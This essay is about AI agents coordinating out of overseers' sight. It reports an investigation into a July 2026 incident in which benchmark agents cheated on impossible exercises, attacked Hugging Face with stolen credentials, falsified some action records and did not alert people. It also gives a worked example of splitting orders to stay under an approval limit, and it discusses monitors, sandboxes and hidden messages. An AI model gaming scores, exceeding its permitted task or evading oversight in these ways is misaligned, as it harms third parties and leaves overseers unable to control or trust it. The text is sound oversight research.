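Agents can coordinate without anyone noticing even when they write plain English. Suppose agents buying twenty laptops at $900 each need a manager's approval for any order above $10,000. A single order would cost $18,000, so they agree to split it into three orders of seven, seven and six laptops. Each order is below the limit, so the manager could miss what they did.

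### Unread, too many, misunderstood or concealed

The simplest reason overseers miss coordination is that nobody reads the agents' messages. A company may keep them only in case of a complaint, or the agents may be talking somewhere their manager doesn't know about. In either case, anyone who read the messages would notice the coordination at once.

There may also be too many messages for a manager to read. If the agents exchange 3,000 messages a day and three messages mention the split, a manager who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Requests for approval can pile up in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 93% of its requests for permission, and that over time people stop paying close attention. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may deserve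 approval. A more useful figure would be how often users approve a request that they would have refused on a careful reading.

The manager may instead read the right message but misunderstand it, for example by taking "7-7-6 as usual" for a delivery schedule. The shorthand in *GlossoGen* and the slang in Emergence's towns could cause similar mistakes.

Finally, the agents may deliberately conceal what they mean, writing "7-7-6 as usual" because they expect the manager to take it for a delivery schedule. Only this case requires an intent to hide something. The message is the same as before, so overseers can't tell from its wording whether the agents meant to mislead anyone, though they might be able to tell from the agents' written reasoning. Researchers are also studying whether models can hide messages inside text that looks ordinary.

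### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

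The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises in which each agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, which the benchmark's developers had not planned.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many wanted a passing score on an exercise they couldn't solve, so they pooled ideas for cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

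The many agents sharing files and tools needed ways to avoid undoing each other's work. An agent could write HOLD to ask the others to wait, or VETO to block a proposal, and a shared resource could have an "owner" responsible for changing it. In one team, an owner stopped responding. A teammate, recalling how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other agents were less careful. One gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied.

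Conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a different agent apparently had the same idea independently and told others to send replies to its mailbox. About eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within minutes an agent inspected it and copied the idea.

The agents also developed something closer to a norm. Some experiments would probably ruin the running agent's chances of a good score, so agents seeking volunteers looked for those that had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their own scores. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to "please honor commit", and the volunteer reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead.

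Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The investigators describe only one agent that declined to take part at all, because it judged the activity malicious.

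The group could also restrain its members. One agent asked the others for consent before emailing a stranger to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. The agents treated each other as the authority to consult, although none of them had the right to approve these actions.

No agent alerted a person. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the message board. This was a failure of candour, but the agents seem to have made little effort to hide from people. They often tried to get past automated security checks and wanted to mislead a program they wrongly believed would look for cheating. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents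 reasoned about how to avoid human attention.

The coordination probably went unnoticed mainly because nobody was reading the board at the time. The number of messages would not have been much of an obstacle, because by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of them concerned the attack. Ten picked at random would almost certainly have included one about it, though a reader would still have had to understand it. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so it cannot explain why the attack continued until Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

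### Did the conversation cause the attack?

The impossible exercises and the shared incentive to pass them existed before the first message, and many agents found the board only because they were already looking for a way to cheat. This order of events gives little support to the idea that the attack was a case of drift, in which well-behaved agents gradually talked each other into crime.

OpenAI had also unintentionally tested what happens when the accumulated conversation disappears. Agents had used an earlier message board in June. On 6 July, after investigating an outage, OpenAI moved to a new system, which erased the old messages. Within a day of restarting the experiments, new agents were leaving each other messages again. This quick return suggests that the old conversation was not the main cause.

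The habit more likely comes from the models' training. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. One also said that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board.

The conversation still mattered because it gave each agent access to the others' discoveries. The investigators believe that the group reached some goals that no agent could have reached alone. The conversation may also have weakened some agents' objections, as the remark about "peers doing it" suggests. But an AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per agent, and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21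 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

The timing also suggests that opportunity drove participation more than slowly changing norms did. About 20% of agents on the board took part until one of them showed that the attack could work, and then participation rose rapidly to over 90%. HOLD and VETO may well have made the attack larger, because they helped hundreds of agents take part without constantly interfering with each other. But they gave no agent a reason to attack, and they would have been just as useful for repairing software.

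Drift is easier to see in how the agents worked together, which changed systematically from the board's first hours. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but later most messages shared information or ideas. Within days, the agents had mailboxes, job assignments and rules for settling disputes.

Researchers could test how much the board changed the agents' willingness to attack by repeating the exercise on a simulated network. Some agents would get solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and half of each group would find an empty board instead of one full of messages. If agents with solvable tasks also joined an attack after reading the messages, the conversation would be enough to cause attacks without an impossible task. If only agents with impossible tasks joined, and did so at similar rates with either board, the tasks would explain most of the willingness to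 attack.

### Limits of the investigation

The existing records can't replace this experiment because they include only agents that used the board. Wijk and colleagues have no comparable figures for agents that received impossible tasks and never found the board. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on 7–13 July. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the board's activity for that week, so missing messages are probably not the main weakness. However, in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of actions. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

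The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and let them publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, so many of the quotations are paraphrases. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

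The researchers used AI agents for most of the transcript reading and could check only part of the results by hand, so figures such as the 97 in 100 may contain errors. The finding that no agent alerted anyone also depends on this automated reading, although the search covered every transcript they had.

### Why longer conversations might weaken oversight

The concern about unseen coordination can be put as an argument with two premises:

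1. People oversee groups of agents by reading what the agents write.
2. Long interaction makes that writing less informative to outsiders.

If both are true, oversight should weaken as the interaction gets longer.

The first premise describes much of oversight, but not all of it. The July investigation depended on messages and written reasoning, but OpenAI's earlier inquiry began with an outage. The laptop company's manager could also notice $18,000 leaving the account in one day without reading any messages.

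Agents can also coordinate without writing to each other. Anthropic found collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, the agents coordinated prices through public signals, without communicating directly. The groups in the naming game also developed biases that no member had proposed. Reading the agents' messages would not help in such cases, however clear their English was. To detect price coordination, an overseer would have to compare the agents' prices with those of sellers known to act independently.

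The second premise holds only under some conditions. Agents in *GlossoGen* developed shorthand when they needed to be brief, but those in *SCARCE* negotiated at length in ordinary English. On the July board, messages were hard to read from the start. The first one included "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it was asking for suggestions because no other part of the program used the output of the flaw it had to exploit, which made the exercise seem impossible. Other agents often understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Outsiders therefore struggled partly because they lacked context, which can happen even when the conversation is short.

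Outsiders had more to learn as conventions and names accumulated. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Even small gaps in vocabulary can make many messages unclear. If a message contains ten terms and a reader must know all of them to understand it, a reader who knows 95% of the group's terms has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of understanding the message. At 85%, the chance is about 20%.

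Even if both premises are true, oversight weakens only if the agents invent terms faster than the overseers learn them. Agents new to the July board picked up its conventions by reading it, and a person who followed it from the first day could have done the same. The investigators understood more on each visit. The argument applies best to an overseer who arrives late or reads only an occasional sample, so a company could reduce the problem by having the same person follow a team of agents throughout and keep a glossary.

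### Translation, plain English and internal activity

Another model could translate the agents' messages, and the July investigation shows that this can be both useful and risky. Many of the 1,300 transcripts contained millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, they would total about a billion words, which would take one person more than thirty years to read full-time. Wijk and colleagues instead used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got through the material in days.

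The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not notice any analyst lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected it.

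An overseer could test a translator by mixing in messages whose meaning the overseer already knows and counting how many the translator gets right. A model from a different company might be less likely to share the agents' point of view, but it might also miss associations that copies of one model share.

Operators could instead require agents to write in plain English. Developers can probably make models clearer, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than their predecessors. But a model that writes clearly to a person may still abbreviate when it writes to a copy of itself. A program could enforce the rule by showing each message to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation, and returning any message the copy can't explain. This would catch a code such as "K7" but might pass "7-7-6 as usual", which the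 copy could mistake for a delivery schedule.

The rule would also be hard to enforce on a channel the operator doesn't know about. The July agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they tried very hard to get round those instructions. They might have followed a rule about writing style more readily, since it would not have stopped them from passing, but an operator couldn't rely on that.

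The remaining option is to look inside the models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's researchers consider this increasingly urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. What models write may therefore become less informative with each generation, even in short conversations.

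The Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that was more reliable at finding the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens might help decode "K7", because an agent that receives the code has to recover its meaning to act on it. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

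These tools are harder to use on groups, because no single agent has to represent the whole plan. If three agents each place one of the laptop orders, a tool might find nothing in any of them about the $18,000 total. In the July incident, however, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and about the attack, so nobody would have needed to look inside the models. The investigators found no evidence that the agents had tried to disguise that reasoning.

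### What developers now check

Developers can also check agents' actions before they take effect. Martin and colleagues describe several safeguards in Anthropic's November 2026 account of the 1,000 agents that reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards.

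These agents also had an approved place to talk, whereas the July agents had to improvise one. Anthropic's agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a database, and all their requests to it passed through a single gateway, so Anthropic knew where the notes would be. Knowing where to look removes the most basic reason for missing coordination, as long as the agents have no other way to communicate and a person or program reads the notes.

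Some of these precautions followed earlier failures. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* that Anthropic added real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter training controls after Claude agents reached live computer systems during tests. OpenAI lists similar measures for agents that run continuously, along with automatic review, records of what the agents do, and an identity for each agent.

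The July incident shows why identities are useful. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July at least 19 of them had posted the keys needed to check their signatures. The investigators had no such system for most of the messages, so they had to search the transcripts to find who wrote each message in a sample of 100. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases.

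Operators could try to prevent coordination by keeping agents apart, but they would lose some useful work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, as 冷眸 describes it, 45 agents with a shared forum searched open-source software for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because about half of its finds were in code that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But only 12 flaws were found by both, so each approach found some that the other missed.

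A check on individual actions can still miss a plan that is spread across several agents. Each of the three laptop orders costs less than $10,000, so a program that checks orders one at a time will approve them all. A program that adds up the day's orders will catch the split, but only if someone has thought to include that check. Developers could test a more general monitor by dividing harmless but forbidden plans among several agents in a team and counting how many of the plans the monitor reports.
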